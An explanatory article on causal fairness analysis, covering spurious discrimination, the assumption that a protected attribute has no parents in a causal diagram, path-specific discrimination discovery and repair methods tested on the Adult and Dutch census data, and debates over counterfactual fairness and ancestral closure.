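# Spurious discrimination and the assumption that a sensitive attribute has no parents in the causal diagram

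## Causal diagrams, protected attributes and the paths between attribute and outcome

In research on algorithmic fairness, spurious discrimination is a disparity between two groups that arises because another factor influences both group membership and the decision. *Fairness in Decision-Making* (Zhang and Bareinboim, 2017) illustrates it with an invented lawsuit. A firm hires only highly educated applicants, and education makes people in that society less religious, so the firm hires believers less often than non-believers. The question is whether this is discrimination by religion.

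The answer is partly legal and moral, and partly causal. The causal part is whether being religious affects whether someone is hired, and how anyone could tell from the firm's records. Some methods that search data for discrimination handle this part by assuming that nothing in the model causes the protected attribute. The protected attribute, or "sensitive attribute", is the characteristic on which one examines discrimination, here religion. The assumption is false in the lawsuit, because education influences belief. Explaining why that matters requires some vocabulary, most of it from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's theory of causal models.

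### Models and diagrams

A structural causal model, in the definition that Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, take over from Pearl, has four parts:

- observed variables;
- background variables, which stand for everything the modeller leaves unexplained;
- one function for each observed variable, which fixes its value from other observed variables and from background ones;
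- a probability distribution over the background variables.

Each person corresponds to one setting u of the background variables. Given u, the functions determine everything else about that person, and the distribution over u determines how frequent each result is in the population.

For the lawsuit, let X be religious belief (x1 for believers, x0 for non-believers), Z education, W the place where the applicant lives, and Y the hiring decision. Believers tend to live closer to religious institutions. The model is then:

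Z = f_Z(u_Z)

X = f_X(Z, u_X)

W = f_W(X, u_W)

Y = f_Y(X, W, Z)

The firm's real rule is Y = Z, but the court does not know that. In advance, it knows only that the firm had X, W and Z in its database and might have used any of them.

In a causal diagram, each observed variable is a node, and an arrow runs from one variable to another if the first may be an input to the second variable's function. The diagram does not show the functions. Here the arrows are Z → X, Z → Y, X → W, W → Y and X → Y. A double-headed arrow between two variables means they share a hidden cause.

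The names for positions in a causal diagram come from genealogy (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Causal Models*, 2018). Z is a parent of X because an arrow runs directly from Z to X. Z is also an ancestor of W, and W a descendant of Z, because following the arrows forward from Z leads to W. Z is a common cause, or confounder, of X and Y because it influences both. W is a mediator because it lies on a forward path from X to Y.

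An arrow means that one variable may influence another, not that it does, so X → Y belongs in the court's diagram even though the firm in fact ignores religion. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger assumption. Pearl (2009) explains in *Causal inference in statistics* that, in any such diagram, a missing arrow means zero influence, and a missing double-headed arrow means that the background factors of the two variables are uncorrelated. The assumption that X has no parents is therefore strong, because it consists entirely of missing arrows.

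### Observing an attribute and setting it

Ice cream sales and violent crime rise together because hot weather increases both. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016), in *The Effects of Interventions*, use this standard example to distinguish observing a variable from intervening on it. Observing X = x means looking only at the cases where X happens to have that value. Days with low ice cream sales have less crime, since those days tend to be cool. Intervening means setting X to x regardless of its causes. Shutting every ice cream shop, for example, would lower sales without changing crime.

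An intervention that sets X to x replaces the function for X in the model with the constant x and leaves every other function unchanged. In the diagram, it removes all arrows into X. P(y | x) is the probability of outcome y among those with X = x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y if an intervention set X to x for everyone.

Two measures of disparity follow. The total variation compares the groups as one finds them:

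TV = P(y | x1) − P(y | x0)

*Demographic parity* is the requirement that this difference be zero. *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* (2016) uses the same quantity under the name "risk difference". The total effect compares two interventions:

TE = P(y | do(x1)) − P(y | do(x0))

If Z is the only common cause, the terms in the two formulas differ in one place:

P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z | x)

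P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) · P(z)

The observed rate and the interventional rate both average the same outcome rates over the values of Z. The observed rate weights each value of Z by how common it is within the group x, while the interventional rate weights it by how common it is in the whole population.

The weights can matter a great deal. Makhlouf, Zhioua and Palamidessi (2020), in *Survey on Causal-based Machine Learning Fairness Notions*, construct an automated system that decides which teachers to fire, and ask whether it penalises those who start the year with a weak class. The level of the class plays the part of X, and the neighbourhood of the school is a common cause Z. Half the schools are in rich neighbourhoods, where 80% of classes start strong; in poor neighbourhoods only 20% do. The system's firing rates are:

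| | Weak class | Strong class |
|---|---|---|
| Poor neighbourhood | 1% | 2% |
| Rich neighbourhood | 25% | 6.75% |
| Observed overall | 5.8% | 5.8% |
| Under intervention | 13% | 4.4% |

The total variation is zero, so the system would pass a demographic parity check. Yet if every teacher had a weak class, the system would fire 13% of them, about three times as many as if every class were strong. This effect does not appear in the observed figures because weak classes are mostly in poor neighbourhoods, where the system fires hardly anyone. In the hiring case, by contrast, the common cause produces a disparity even though religion has no effect.

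Pearl derives when the two measures agree for the case in which Y depends only on X and on background factors u_Y. Under an intervention that sets X to x, the average outcome is the average of f_Y(x, u_Y) over everyone. Under observation, it is the same average taken only over the people who have X = x. The two are equal if u_Y is independent of X, meaning that people who have X = x do not differ from other people in the other factors that affect Y. Randomising X in an experiment ensures this independence.

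Diagrams give the same result without the algebra. To compute P(y | do(x)) one can always average over the parents of X, provided one has measured them. If X has no parents, there is nothing to average over, the intervention has no arrows to erase, and P(y | do(x)) equals P(y | x). Pearl, Glymour and Jewell describe such data as having arisen "as if randomized". The conclusion requires that X share no hidden cause with Y either. (The two measures can also agree by coincidence, when the contributions of several common causes happen to cancel.)

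### Had X been x0

A rejected applicant would ask whether the firm would have hired them had they not been a believer. This is a counterfactual question about one person, so interventions on a whole population do not quite answer it. Y_x0(u) denotes the value Y would take for person u if X were x0, and P(Y_x0 = y | x1) denotes the probability that members of group x1 would have had outcome y had they been x0.

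*What-is and How-to for Fairness in Machine Learning* (Tang, Zhang and Zhang, 2023) describes the calculation in three steps. One first infers what one can about the person's background factors from the observed data, then replaces the function for X with X = x0, and finally runs the altered model with those background factors to get Y.

Changing X can affect only the descendants of X. Suppose the applicant is a believer with little schooling. Had this applicant been a non-believer, the place of residence (W) might have differed, since W is a descendant of X, but the schooling (Z) would have been the same, since Z is not. The counterfactual holds the common cause fixed by construction. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the formalism rules out reasoning from a supposition back to its causes, such as inferring that a non-believer would probably have been better educated.

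Nobody can assign people a religion or a race in a trial, and Plečko and Bareinboim grant that no one intends to set a protected attribute literally. They defend the notation as a way to separate the sources of a disparity, and argue that the quantity it denotes has a definite meaning once one has a model, even if no one could carry out the intervention.

### Three kinds of path

A path is any chain of arrows connecting two variables, whichever way the arrows point. In the hiring diagram, three paths join belief and hiring:

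- **Direct:** X → Y. The firm looks at the applicant's religion.
- **Indirect:** X → W → Y. Religion influences where people live, and the firm looks at the address.
- **Spurious:** X ← Z → Y. Education influences religion, and the firm looks at education.

Direct and indirect paths are causal because their arrows all lead from X to Y. A spurious path is a back-door path, one that begins with an arrow into X. A back-door path is blocked, and so carries no association, if two of its arrows point into the same variable, unless the analysis conditions on that variable or one of its descendants.

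*Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains why the spurious path plays no part in any analysis of interventions. Setting X cuts the arrow from the common cause to X, so the common cause affects Y equally whichever value X is set to. Total variation instead compares observed groups, which differ in the common cause as well as in X, so it also includes the common cause's effect on Y. *Automatic Causal Fairness Analysis with LLM-Generated Reporting* (2026) expresses total variation as the sum of the total effect and a spurious effect. In its example, women's probability of low income is about 19 points higher than men's, and the direct effect accounts for about 16 points.

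The total effect combines the direct and indirect paths. Plečko and Bareinboim show how much this can conceal, using a simplified model of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men's admission rate was 14 percentage points above women's. In their first version, 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments. Science departments admit 80% of applicants and the others admit 10%, and no department considers sex, so 59% of men and 45% of women are admitted. In their second version, the choice of department makes no difference, and the university admits 24% of men and 10% of women because of their sex. Sex has no parents in either version, so the 14-point gap is an effect of sex in both, but it arises through choice of department in the first and directly in the second. To isolate one path, researchers use a path-specific effect, which lets a change in X reach Y only along the paths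 they choose.

The diagram with X, Y, common causes Z and mediators W is used so often that it has a name, the standard fairness model. Z and W can each contain many variables, and the analyst does not have to specify how the variables within a group affect one another. Plečko and Bareinboim apply the model to COMPAS, a tool that courts in Broward County, Florida, used to predict reoffending. COMPAS classified non-white defendants as high-risk at a rate 9 percentage points higher than white defendants. Race is X, the record of offences and the degree of the charge are W, and age and sex are Z. Age does not cause race, so the model also permits a double-headed arrow between Z and X, which represents an association that originates outside the model. Current work on text generation also uses this model, including *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026).

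Anti-discrimination law similarly distinguishes disparate treatment, the use of the protected attribute itself in a decision, from disparate impact, a marked difference in outcomes between groups under a rule that is neutral on its face. A defendant may be able to justify disparate impact by business necessity. Zhang and Bareinboim match disparate treatment to the direct path and disparate impact to both the indirect and spurious paths. Including the spurious path is contestable because, as *Achieving non-discrimination in data release* observes, discrimination claims usually require a causal connection between the attribute and the decision.

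### The no-parents assumption

The assumption is that no arrow in the diagram points into X, which makes X a root node. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) adopts this condition, stating that the sensitive attribute "can only be a root node".

In the hiring diagram, assuming that religion (X) has no parents removes the arrow Z → X, and with it the path X ← Z → Y. Education (Z) still influences hiring (Y) but no longer affects religion. The remaining paths between X and Y, X → Y and X → W → Y, are both causal. If X also shares no hidden cause with any other variable, it is exogenous. The total variation then equals the total effect, and an analyst can interpret the whole observed gap as the effect of religion on an applicant's chances. But if a hidden cause, drawn as a double-headed arrow, still links X to education or hiring, a spurious path remains even though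 X has no observed parents.

Zhang and Bareinboim describe the assumption that the sensitive attribute has no parents in the causal diagram as "no spurious discrimination". They name one discrimination discovery method that relies on it, which Zhang, Wu and Wu (2016) propose in *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination*.

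## How a discrimination-discovery method relies on the assumption

The method Zhang and Bareinboim name tests a table of past decisions separately for direct and indirect discrimination. Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu, computer scientists at the University of Arkansas, designed it because total variation counts all differences between two groups as discrimination, even those a bank or an employer could justify.

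Their example is a bank that decides on loans. Race (X) may influence the decision (Y) directly, through the applicant's zip code, or through the applicant's income. A bank can reasonably refuse a loan because of low income, so the path through income explains part of the gap. Refusing people because of their neighbourhood (redlining) has no such excuse. The method has four steps:

1. Learn a causal diagram from the data.
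2. Mark the "redlining attributes", meaning those whose use in the decision nobody can objectively justify. The analyst has to choose them, since the data cannot settle what counts as a justification.
3. Compute the path-specific effect of X on Y along the direct arrow, and a second one along all causal paths that pass through a redlining attribute.
4. Report direct or indirect discrimination if the corresponding effect exceeds a threshold τ.

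The researchers set τ at 0.05, a difference of five percentage points, which they attribute to British sex discrimination legislation of 1975. They compare the groups in both directions, so the method can also detect discrimination against the group that usually has the advantage.

Before computing any effect, *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* assumes that the protected attribute has no parents in the causal diagram. It calls this assumption reasonable, and the only reason it gives is that such an attribute is "always an inherent nature of an individual".

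### Computing an effect along chosen paths

Let x1 now stand for the advantaged group, x0 for the disadvantaged group and y for the favourable decision. For a chosen set of causal paths π, the effect is:

SE_π(x1, x0) = P(y | do(x1 along π)) − P(y | do(x0))

The first term is the probability of a favourable decision if X were set to x1 along the paths in π and to x0 along all other paths.

To estimate this from records, the method uses the fact that a diagram without hidden common causes splits the joint distribution into a product of tables. Each variable has one table, which gives its probabilities for every combination of its parents' values. An intervention on X removes X's own table from the product and fixes the value of X in the tables of its children. For a path-specific effect, one enters x1 in the tables of those children that begin a path in π, and x0 in the tables of the other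 children. In the bank example, with R for zip code and W for income, this gives:

Direct effect = Σ_{r,w} P(y | x1, r, w) · P(r | x0) · P(w | x0) − P(y | x0)

Indirect effect = Σ_{r,w} P(y | x0, r, w) · P(r | x1) · P(w | x0) − P(y | x0)

The direct effect is the change in black applicants' approval rate if the bank believed they were white but their addresses and incomes stayed the same. The indirect effect is the change if they had white applicants' addresses but the bank still knew they were black.

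Both are cases of one general formula. Let S be the children of X that begin a path in π, S̄ the other children, and O the variables that are neither X nor its children. Write pa(V) for the parents of V, and pa′(V) for its parents other than X. Then:

SE_π(x1, x0) = Σ ∏_{G in S} P(g | x1, pa′(G)) · ∏_{H in S̄} P(h | x0, pa′(H)) · ∏_{V in O} P(v | pa(V)) − P(y | x0)

The sum runs over all variables except X and Y. For the direct effect, S contains only Y. The direct and indirect effects need not add up to the combined effect along both sets of paths, because the two influences can interact.

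The direct effect can always be computed this way, but the indirect effect sometimes cannot. Suppose income influences the loan both through zip code and by a separate arrow. Income would then need its value under x1 on the path through zip code and its value under x0 on the other path, and no applicant in the data has both incomes. In that case, the method in the 2017 conference version of *A causal framework for discovering and removing direct and indirect discrimination* returns "unknown" for indirect discrimination. A later journal article by Zhang, Wu and Wu, *Causal Modeling-Based Discrimination Discovery and Removal*, derives an upper and a lower bound instead.

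### Where the assumption enters the formulas

The definition of a path-specific effect subtracts P(y | do(x0)), but the formulas for computing it subtract P(y | x0). A similar replacement of interventional by observed probabilities occurs when π contains every causal path from X to Y. The effect along π is then the total effect, and the researchers equate it with the total variation:

P(y | do(x1)) − P(y | do(x0)) = P(y | x1) − P(y | x0)

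They present both steps as following directly from the product of tables, and do not mention the no-parents assumption at either point. Both steps need it, as one can see by writing out the two probabilities:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ ∏_{V ≠ X} P(v | pa(V))

P(y | x) = Σ [P(x | pa(X)) / P(x)] · ∏_{V ≠ X} P(v | pa(V))

The two lines differ only in the ratio in square brackets. If X has no parents, P(x | pa(X)) is P(x), so the ratio is 1 and the lines agree. If X has a parent Z, the ratio is P(x | z) / P(x), which by Bayes' rule equals P(z | x) / P(z), the factor that turns population weights into group weights.

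In the hiring case, the first term of the direct effect would average over the education of all applicants, but the subtracted term would average over that of group x0 alone. The direct effect could therefore differ from zero even for a firm that ignores religion.

The product of tables also requires that no two variables share a hidden cause. Zhang and colleagues state this condition in the journal article by assuming that all background variables are mutually independent. Together with the no-parents assumption, this makes X exogenous. They describe the direct effect as the expected change for members of the disadvantaged group, whereas its definition concerns a whole population set to x0. Their reading also depends on X being exogenous, because the two quantities are then equal.

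When the data include all the common causes, the method does not need to replace P(y | do(x0)) with P(y | x0). It could compute P(y | do(x0)) from the same tables it uses for the first term, whether or not X has parents. This change alone would make the path-specific effects correct, but they would no longer account for the whole observed gap, and the method has no term for the remainder.

### Learning the diagram, and the links that tiers allow

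To learn the diagram, the researchers use the PC algorithm, a standard procedure based on tests of independence. It starts with a link between every pair of variables and deletes a link if its two variables are independent given some set of the others. It then orients as many of the remaining links as the pattern of independences allows. The running time grows exponentially with the number of attributes and the number of values per attribute, so the researchers reduce each attribute to two values. In their related work on data release, the algorithm took 52 seconds on the reduced version of one dataset and about 75 minutes on the original.

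Independence tests often leave the direction of a link open. Bonchi, Hajian and colleagues (2015), in *Exposing the Probabilistic Causal Structure of Discrimination*, note that A → B → C and C → B → A imply the same independences, so the data cannot favour either. Knowing the order of events in a person's life can help settle the direction. Income cannot cause sex, for example, because a person has a sex before they have any income. The analyst therefore sorts the variables into tiers in time order and forbids arrows from a later tier to an earlier one.

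The researchers test their method on the Dutch census of 2001 and on Adult, a census dataset that is a common benchmark in fairness research. For Adult, they put sex, age, native country and race in the first tier, education and marital status in the second, and the remaining attributes, including income, in the third. The Dutch tiers are similar, with sex, age and country of birth in the first.

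These tiers enforce only part of the no-parents assumption. They exclude education → sex, but a variable can still cause others in its own tier. *Causal Discovery for Fairness* (Binkytė, Makhlouf and colleagues, 2023) states this rule for tiers of this kind. Age → sex and race → sex are therefore still allowed. Both are absurd as causal claims, but the PC algorithm works from associations, and it will link sex to age if the men and women in a dataset differ in age.

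In the Adult data they do. Binkytė and colleagues ran PC and two other algorithms, FCI and GES, on a smaller set of Adult variables, with sex and age in the first tier. All three produced a link between sex and age and left its direction open. The researchers then computed the effects of sex on income for each possible direction:

| Algorithm and effect | sex → age | age → sex |
|---|---|---|
| GES, total effect | 0.196 | 0.157 |
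| PC and FCI, indirect effect through redlining attributes | 0.184 | −0.003 |

The indirect effects in the second row are for diagrams in which education influences marital status. With sex → age, sex has no parents and the total effect is the whole observed gap. Reversing the arrow makes age a common cause, so about four points of the gap are no longer an effect of sex, and the indirect effect falls from far above the 0.05 threshold to practically zero. Part of the reason is that Binkytė and colleagues count age as a redlining attribute, so the arrow sex → age adds another path to the indirect effect. Zhang, Wu and Wu count only marital status, so the same reversal might not change their figure as much.

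Anyone who assumes that sex has no parents must draw a link between sex and age as sex → age. Age then becomes a mediator, and if the diagram also contains age → marital status → income, the whole path from sex to income counts towards indirect discrimination by sex.

### Results on the two datasets

For both datasets, the researchers treat sex as X and marital status as the only redlining attribute. The outcome is high income in the Adult data and a well-paid occupation in the Dutch data.

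| | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Verdict at τ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 0.025 | 0.175 | Indirect discrimination against women |
| Dutch census | 0.220 | 0.001 | Direct discrimination against women |

The Adult figure of 0.175 means that women's probability of a high income would rise by 17.5 percentage points if the paths through marital status operated as they do for men and all other paths stayed the same. This finding of discrimination depends on treating marital status as a redlining attribute. An analyst who considered marital status a legitimate influence on income would have found neither direct nor indirect discrimination in the Adult data, since the direct effect is below the threshold.

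The direct effect in the Dutch data is far above the threshold, but "direct" means only that no other recorded variable carries the effect. Dutch women may, for example, have applied for different jobs than men. If the census did not record applications, the direct effect would include the influence of sex on them, and the method would attribute that influence to how employers treated women.

### Repairing the data

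When the method finds discrimination, a second algorithm produces a corrected dataset. It changes only one table, P(y | pa(Y)), which gives the probability of a favourable decision for each combination of the decision's parents. The new table P′ has to minimise

Σ_v (P′(v) − P(v))²

which is the squared distance between the new and old joint distributions, under the condition that the direct and indirect effects, in both directions, do not exceed τ. This is a quadratic programming problem, and standard software solves it. The algorithm then draws a new dataset from the altered distribution.

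The method changes only this table because the table contains the relation between the decision and the other attributes, which a classifier trained on the data learns. If the indirect effect can't be computed, the 2016 version first deletes the arrows into Y that are on the problematic paths through redlining attributes.

After the repair, the direct and indirect effects were 0.013 and 0.049 in the Adult data, and 0.050 and 0.001 in the Dutch data. Since the algorithm changes as little as it can, the effects that had exceeded the threshold should end up close to it.

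A harder test is whether a classifier trained on repaired data makes acceptable decisions about new people. The researchers split the Adult data, repaired the training part, and trained a support vector machine and a decision tree on it. They compared their repair with three earlier ones. Disparate impact removal changes the other attributes so that they no longer predict X. Local massaging changes some of the recorded decisions, and local preferential sampling changes how often certain records appear. The results for the support vector machine were:

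| | Path-specific repair | Disparate impact removal | Local massaging | Local preferential sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, direct effect | 0.013 | 0.001 | −0.142 | −0.142 |
| Training data, indirect effect | 0.049 | 0.050 | 0.288 | 0.174 |
| Distortion of training data (χ², in ten thousands) | 1.620 | 7.031 | 1.924 | 1.292 |
| Predictions, direct effect | 0.023 | 0.005 | −0.124 | −0.051 |
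| Predictions, indirect effect | 0.041 | 0.167 | 0.271 | 0.192 |
| Accuracy | 80.5% | 81.5% | 76.8% | 76.6% |

The decision tree gave nearly the same figures. Only the path-specific repair kept both effects in the predictions under 0.05, and its accuracy was about one point lower than that of disparate impact removal. The comparison somewhat favours the path-specific repair, because the other methods were designed for different goals and the researchers score all four by the effects that their own algorithm constrains.

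Those scores also depend on the no-parents assumption. The repair and the check that follows it both subtract P(y | x0). If sex had a parent in the true diagram, the repair would adjust decisions to offset a difference that sex did not produce, and the adjusted decisions would pass the check.

### Two related methods

*Achieving non-discrimination in data release*, by the same three researchers, deals only with direct discrimination and does not use the no-parents assumption. It compares the two groups within subpopulations whose members have the same values for certain other attributes. These attributes must block every path between X and Y except the direct arrow, and must not include any consequence of the decision.

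A hypothetical example shows why the choice of attributes matters. A university's admission rate is ten percentage points lower for women than for men, both among applicants with low test scores and among those with high scores. Within each major, however, the university admits women and men at equal rates. Sex influences the choice of major, so comparing applicants with the same test scores leaves the path sex → major → admission open. The ten-point gap is therefore not evidence of direct discrimination.

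The researchers prove that it is enough to examine all the parents of Y other than X. If the difference is below τ in every group whose members share the same values of these attributes, it is below τ in every other valid comparison. Conditioning on these parents also blocks back-door paths such as X ← Z → Y, where the common cause Z is a parent of Y. The answer is therefore the same whichever way the arrow between X and Z points, provided no hidden cause connects X and Y.

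On the Dutch data this approach agrees with the path-specific method. Within groups of people with the same education and age, the difference in favour of men ranges from 0.062 to 0.435 across the 12 groups, with a mean of 0.222, against a direct effect of 0.220. On the Adult data the two methods disagree. The path-specific method found a direct effect of 0.025 and hence no direct discrimination. The mean difference within groups was only 0.004, but an average can hide opposite differences. Men were ahead by more than 0.05 in 90 of the 376 groups and women in another 49, so the data failed the test. With so many groups, some of the extreme values probably come from small numbers of people, but the Adult data also failed a looser criterion that allows for such noise.

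Bonchi and colleagues use a different theory of causation, from the philosopher Patrick Suppes, in which an earlier event is a candidate cause of a later one if it raises the later one's probability. Each node in their "Suppes-Bayes causal network" is a single value of an attribute, such as "sex = female". An arrow from u to v is possible if u's attribute is not in a later tier than v's and P(v | u) exceeds P(v | not u). The method then searches for the set of possible arrows that scores best on a measure that rewards fit to the data and penalises complexity.

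This method allows the protected attribute to have parents. For the Adult dataset, its first tier contains age, race, sex and native country, and arrows within a tier are allowed, so "age = young" could be a parent of "sex = female". Bonchi and colleagues also discuss the underlying problem. Women in a credit dataset may have low incomes because of their sex, or merely because of how the data was collected, and they would count only the first as a route for discrimination.

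To measure discrimination, Bonchi and colleagues simulate random walks that start at a group's node and follow arrows forward, choosing each arrow with probability proportional to its weight. The group's score is the share of walks that reach the unfavourable decision before the favourable one. Zhang and colleagues object that it is unclear how this score relates to practical measures such as a difference in decision rates. They also say the network is impractical to build when there are many attribute values, although Bonchi and colleagues report build times of seconds for Adult and a few minutes for a dataset with 386 nodes.

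The walks only follow arrows forwards, so they cannot take a path such as X ← Z → Y. But a common cause can still affect the score through the weights. The weight of an arrow from v to u is P(u | v) − P(u | not v), the observed difference in the rate of u between people with and without v. If Z influences both sex and income, the weight on any arrow from sex to income includes Z's contribution, and the method treats all of that weight as causal.

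## Why the attribute is assumed to have no parents, and what this asserts

Zhang, Wu and Wu defend the no-parents assumption in one phrase, by appealing to the "inherent nature" of a person. Other researchers give fuller reasons, but these reasons support different claims, some much stronger than others.

### Three claims about the attribute

Terms such as "root node", "exogenous" and "unconfounded" can refer to any of three claims:

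- **No measured cause:** no variable in the dataset influences X.
- **No hidden common cause:** no variable outside the dataset influences both X and something in it.
- **Ignorability:** X is independent of the values that the other variables would take under X = x1, and of those they would take under X = x0.

An analyst can ensure that X has no measured cause by measuring fewer variables. If the firm in the lawsuit had kept no record of education, no variable in its database would influence religion, and X would have no parents in the diagram. Education would still influence both religion and hiring, but as a hidden common cause.

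A protected attribute X could have causes and still be ignorable with respect to the outcome, provided those causes influence the outcome only through X. In a drug trial, for example, a coin toss may determine a patient's treatment but affects nothing else.

### The comparison with a randomised trial

Fawkes, Evans and Sejdinovic (2022), in *Selection, Ignorability and Challenges with Causal Fairness*, show that ignorability follows if X has no measured cause and no hidden common cause, and all background variables are mutually independent. Let V stand for all variables other than X, and U_V for their background variables. If X has no parents, its value depends only on its own background variable:

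X = f_X(U_X)

Under an intervention that sets X to x, the other functions determine V from x and U_V, through some combined function g:

V_x = g(x, U_V)

X depends only on U_X, and V_x only on U_V. Since U_X and U_V are independent, X is independent of V_x for every x. If X had a measured parent Z, the background variable of Z would affect both X and V_x, and the argument would fail. It would also fail if a hidden common cause made U_X and U_V dependent. (The way people enter a dataset can create such a dependence too, even without a common cause.)

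Ignorability leads to a simple rule for counterfactuals:

P(V_x1 = v | x0) = P(V_x1 = v | x1) = P(V = v | x1)

The first equality is ignorability, and the second holds because people in group x1 already have X = x1. Group x1 therefore shows how group x0 would have looked had its members been x1. Medical researchers reason the same way when they use the treated patients in a trial to estimate how the untreated ones would have fared if treated, which they can do because chance alone decided who received the treatment. Fawkes and colleagues object that ignorability is usually not guaranteed for protected attributes.

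The main example is a dataset of US law students that contains race, sex, college grades and scores on the law school admission test. If sex were ignorable among applicants, all the men who applied would still have gone to college and taken the test had they been born female. In that case, their grades and scores would also have had the same distribution as those of the women who applied.

Ignorability gives the wrong answer in the lawsuit. It implies that the believers would have been hired at the non-believers' higher rate if they had not been believers. In fact, their education and the firm's decisions would have been the same.

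Ignorability also requires any variable that X does not influence to be independent of X, because such a variable has the same value under x0 and x1. Every variable associated with X must therefore be an effect of X. *Do Counterfactually Fair Image Classifiers Satisfy Group Fairness?* (2026) makes this claim about sex and race in tabular data, on the ground that they usually represent "immutable genetic information". For race, the claim implies that if children of different races tend to be born in different neighbourhoods, their race causes the difference.

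Even when ignorability holds, it describes groups, not individuals. Silva (2024), in *Counterfactual Fairness Is Not Demographic Parity, and Other Observations*, shows this with normally distributed scores. Suppose that scores have mean 0 and variance 1 under both x0 and x1, and that a person in group x0 scores s. This person's score under x1 has mean ρs and variance 1 − ρ², where ρ is the correlation between a person's two scores. If ρ is 1, the person would also have scored s under x1, but if ρ is 0, s gives no information about the score under x1. No data can determine ρ, because nobody has both scores.

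### Reasons from the order of events

The most common reason for assuming that the attribute has no parents is that later events cannot cause an attribute a person already has. The tiers that Zhang, Wu and Wu use rest on the same reason. *Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* quotes a version of this argument from Kaufman and Cooper, who say that a person's race precedes their measured social, physiological and psychological status. *The impact of neighborhood-level racial and economic segregation on low-risk cesarean delivery* applies similar reasoning to births. None of its measured variables has a causal path to the mother's race or ethnicity, so the researchers treat education, insurance, prenatal care, diabetes and several other variables as potential mediators.

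This argument excludes later events as causes of X, but not earlier ones, such as the circumstances of a person's parents. A measurement from adulthood can also stand in for something earlier. An adult's education, for instance, partly reflects their parents' education, which may predate the person's birth. If all the measurements concern later life, the argument can show that X has no measured cause, but it cannot exclude a hidden common cause.

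*Relative Roles of Race Versus Socioeconomic Position in Studies of Health Inequalities* similarly argues that socioeconomic position at birth may confound the effect of race because of earlier social and historical processes. The gap that remains after adjusting for socioeconomic position estimates the whole effect of race if position is a confounder, but only the direct effect if it is a mediator.

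### Ancestral closure

A different argument for the assumption concerns which attributes society should protect. It goes back to Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, who proposed that a prediction is fair to a person if it would have been the same had the person belonged to another group. Formally, a predictor Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every group x, every alternative x′ and all values v of a person's other attributes,

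P(Ŷ_x = y | x, v) = P(Ŷ_x′ = y | x, v)

A change in the sensitive attribute X affects only the descendants of X, so any predictor that uses only non-descendants is counterfactually fair. The parents of X are non-descendants. A lender could therefore ignore an applicant's race, use the race of the applicant's mother instead, and still satisfy counterfactual fairness.

Kusner and colleagues accept this consequence. They argue that if it seems counterintuitive, the problem is the choice of protected attributes, not the criterion. If the mother's race is a parent of race in the diagram, the mother's race should be protected too. They write that one should "typically" expect the protected set to contain every cause of its members, a property called ancestral closure.

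Closure keeps every arrow in the diagram, so race still has a parent in this example, but the set of race and mother's race has no parent outside it. If X stands for this set, X has no parents. The question is then how the outcome would change if both the applicant's race and the mother's race were different.

Protecting more attributes cannot show that no hidden common cause exists. Kusner and colleagues claim separately, in a passing remark, that X and Y are unconfounded, "as expected for demographic attributes". From this they conclude that any association between X and Y is due to X causing Y. They don't explain there why they expect demographic attributes to be unconfounded.

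In *On Testing for Discrimination Using Causal Models*, Chockler and Halpern (2022) give a more practical argument for closure. They imagine a regulator who checks a bank's software by changing an applicant's sensitive attributes in a causal model and seeing whether the decision changes. A bank could get around this check on religion by using the religion of the applicant's parents, which is a good proxy. Changing the applicant's own religion in the model would not change the parents' religion, so the decision would stay the same. Chockler and Halpern therefore require the regulator to treat all ancestors of a sensitive attribute as sensitive.

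This is easy to accept for parents' religion, which a bank has no good reason to consider, but harder to accept in the lawsuit, where education influences religion. Closure would make education a protected attribute, so the firm could no longer select applicants by it. Chockler and Halpern let a regulator approve variables, such as salary, that correlate with sensitive ones if the bank can show business necessity. The firm could presumably request the same for education, but the regulator would then have to decide whether using this common cause is legitimate, which closure was supposed to settle.

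### Is closure a requirement?

Fawkes and colleagues describe closure as an explicit requirement of counterfactual fairness. They use the term more broadly, so that it also excludes hidden causes that X shares with other variables. Almost all the models they found in the literature on fairness and counterfactuals combine closure with independent background variables, some only implicitly.

Silva, who co-wrote *Counterfactual Fairness*, replies that closure was "never a fundamental property" of the criterion. The original paper states that a predictor may use a parent of X. Silva explains that the passage on closure grew out of a discussion with conference reviewers and was only meant to show why someone might reconsider which attributes to protect. Silva accepts the blame for its confusing wording. Someone who does not think it wrong to leave a cause of X unprotected can use that cause in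 the prediction.

Silva is right about the definition, which works for any protected set. However, the criticism by Fawkes and colleagues applies to every model with closure and independent background variables, whether or not the criterion requires closure. Many published models fit this description. Silva considers this irrelevant because these models were meant to introduce new concepts with simple examples.

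The two readings lead to different verdicts on the firm in the lawsuit. If education is unprotected, a firm that hires by education alone is counterfactually fair, even though it hires believers less often. With closure and independent background variables, a counterfactually fair predictor cannot produce such a gap. Fawkes and colleagues prove that it must satisfy demographic parity, and the proof takes four steps:

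P(Ŷ = y | x1) = P(Ŷ_x1 = y | x1), because group x1 already has X = x1

= P(Ŷ_x1 = y | x0), by ignorability

= P(Ŷ_x0 = y | x0), by counterfactual fairness

= P(Ŷ = y | x0), because group x0 already has X = x0

The converse is false. As Silva shows with the normally distributed scores, a predictor can satisfy demographic parity without being counterfactually fair.

### Sex, race, religion, disability and nationality

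Sex at birth fits the assumption best. Fawkes and colleagues are willing to assume that it is ignorable in the general population because it is close to random, so the population resembles a very large trial. They consider even this an approximation, and it may not hold within a selected group such as law school applicants.

The assumption fits **race** much worse. In the United States, the race a child is born into correlates with the family's education, wealth and neighbourhood, which are likely to affect almost every later outcome. Fawkes and colleagues therefore decline to assume that race is ignorable in any population. Treating the parents' race as a protected attribute too does not solve the problem, because it correlates with the same circumstances one generation earlier. *Partial Identification Approach to Counterfactual Fairness Assessment* (2025) accordingly includes birthplace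 in its diagram as a common cause of race and a score that predicts reoffending.

**Religion** has obvious causes, such as the religion of one's parents. Parents' religion can also influence their child's career in other ways, such as through the school they choose. Even the argument from the order of events fails, because adults can convert.

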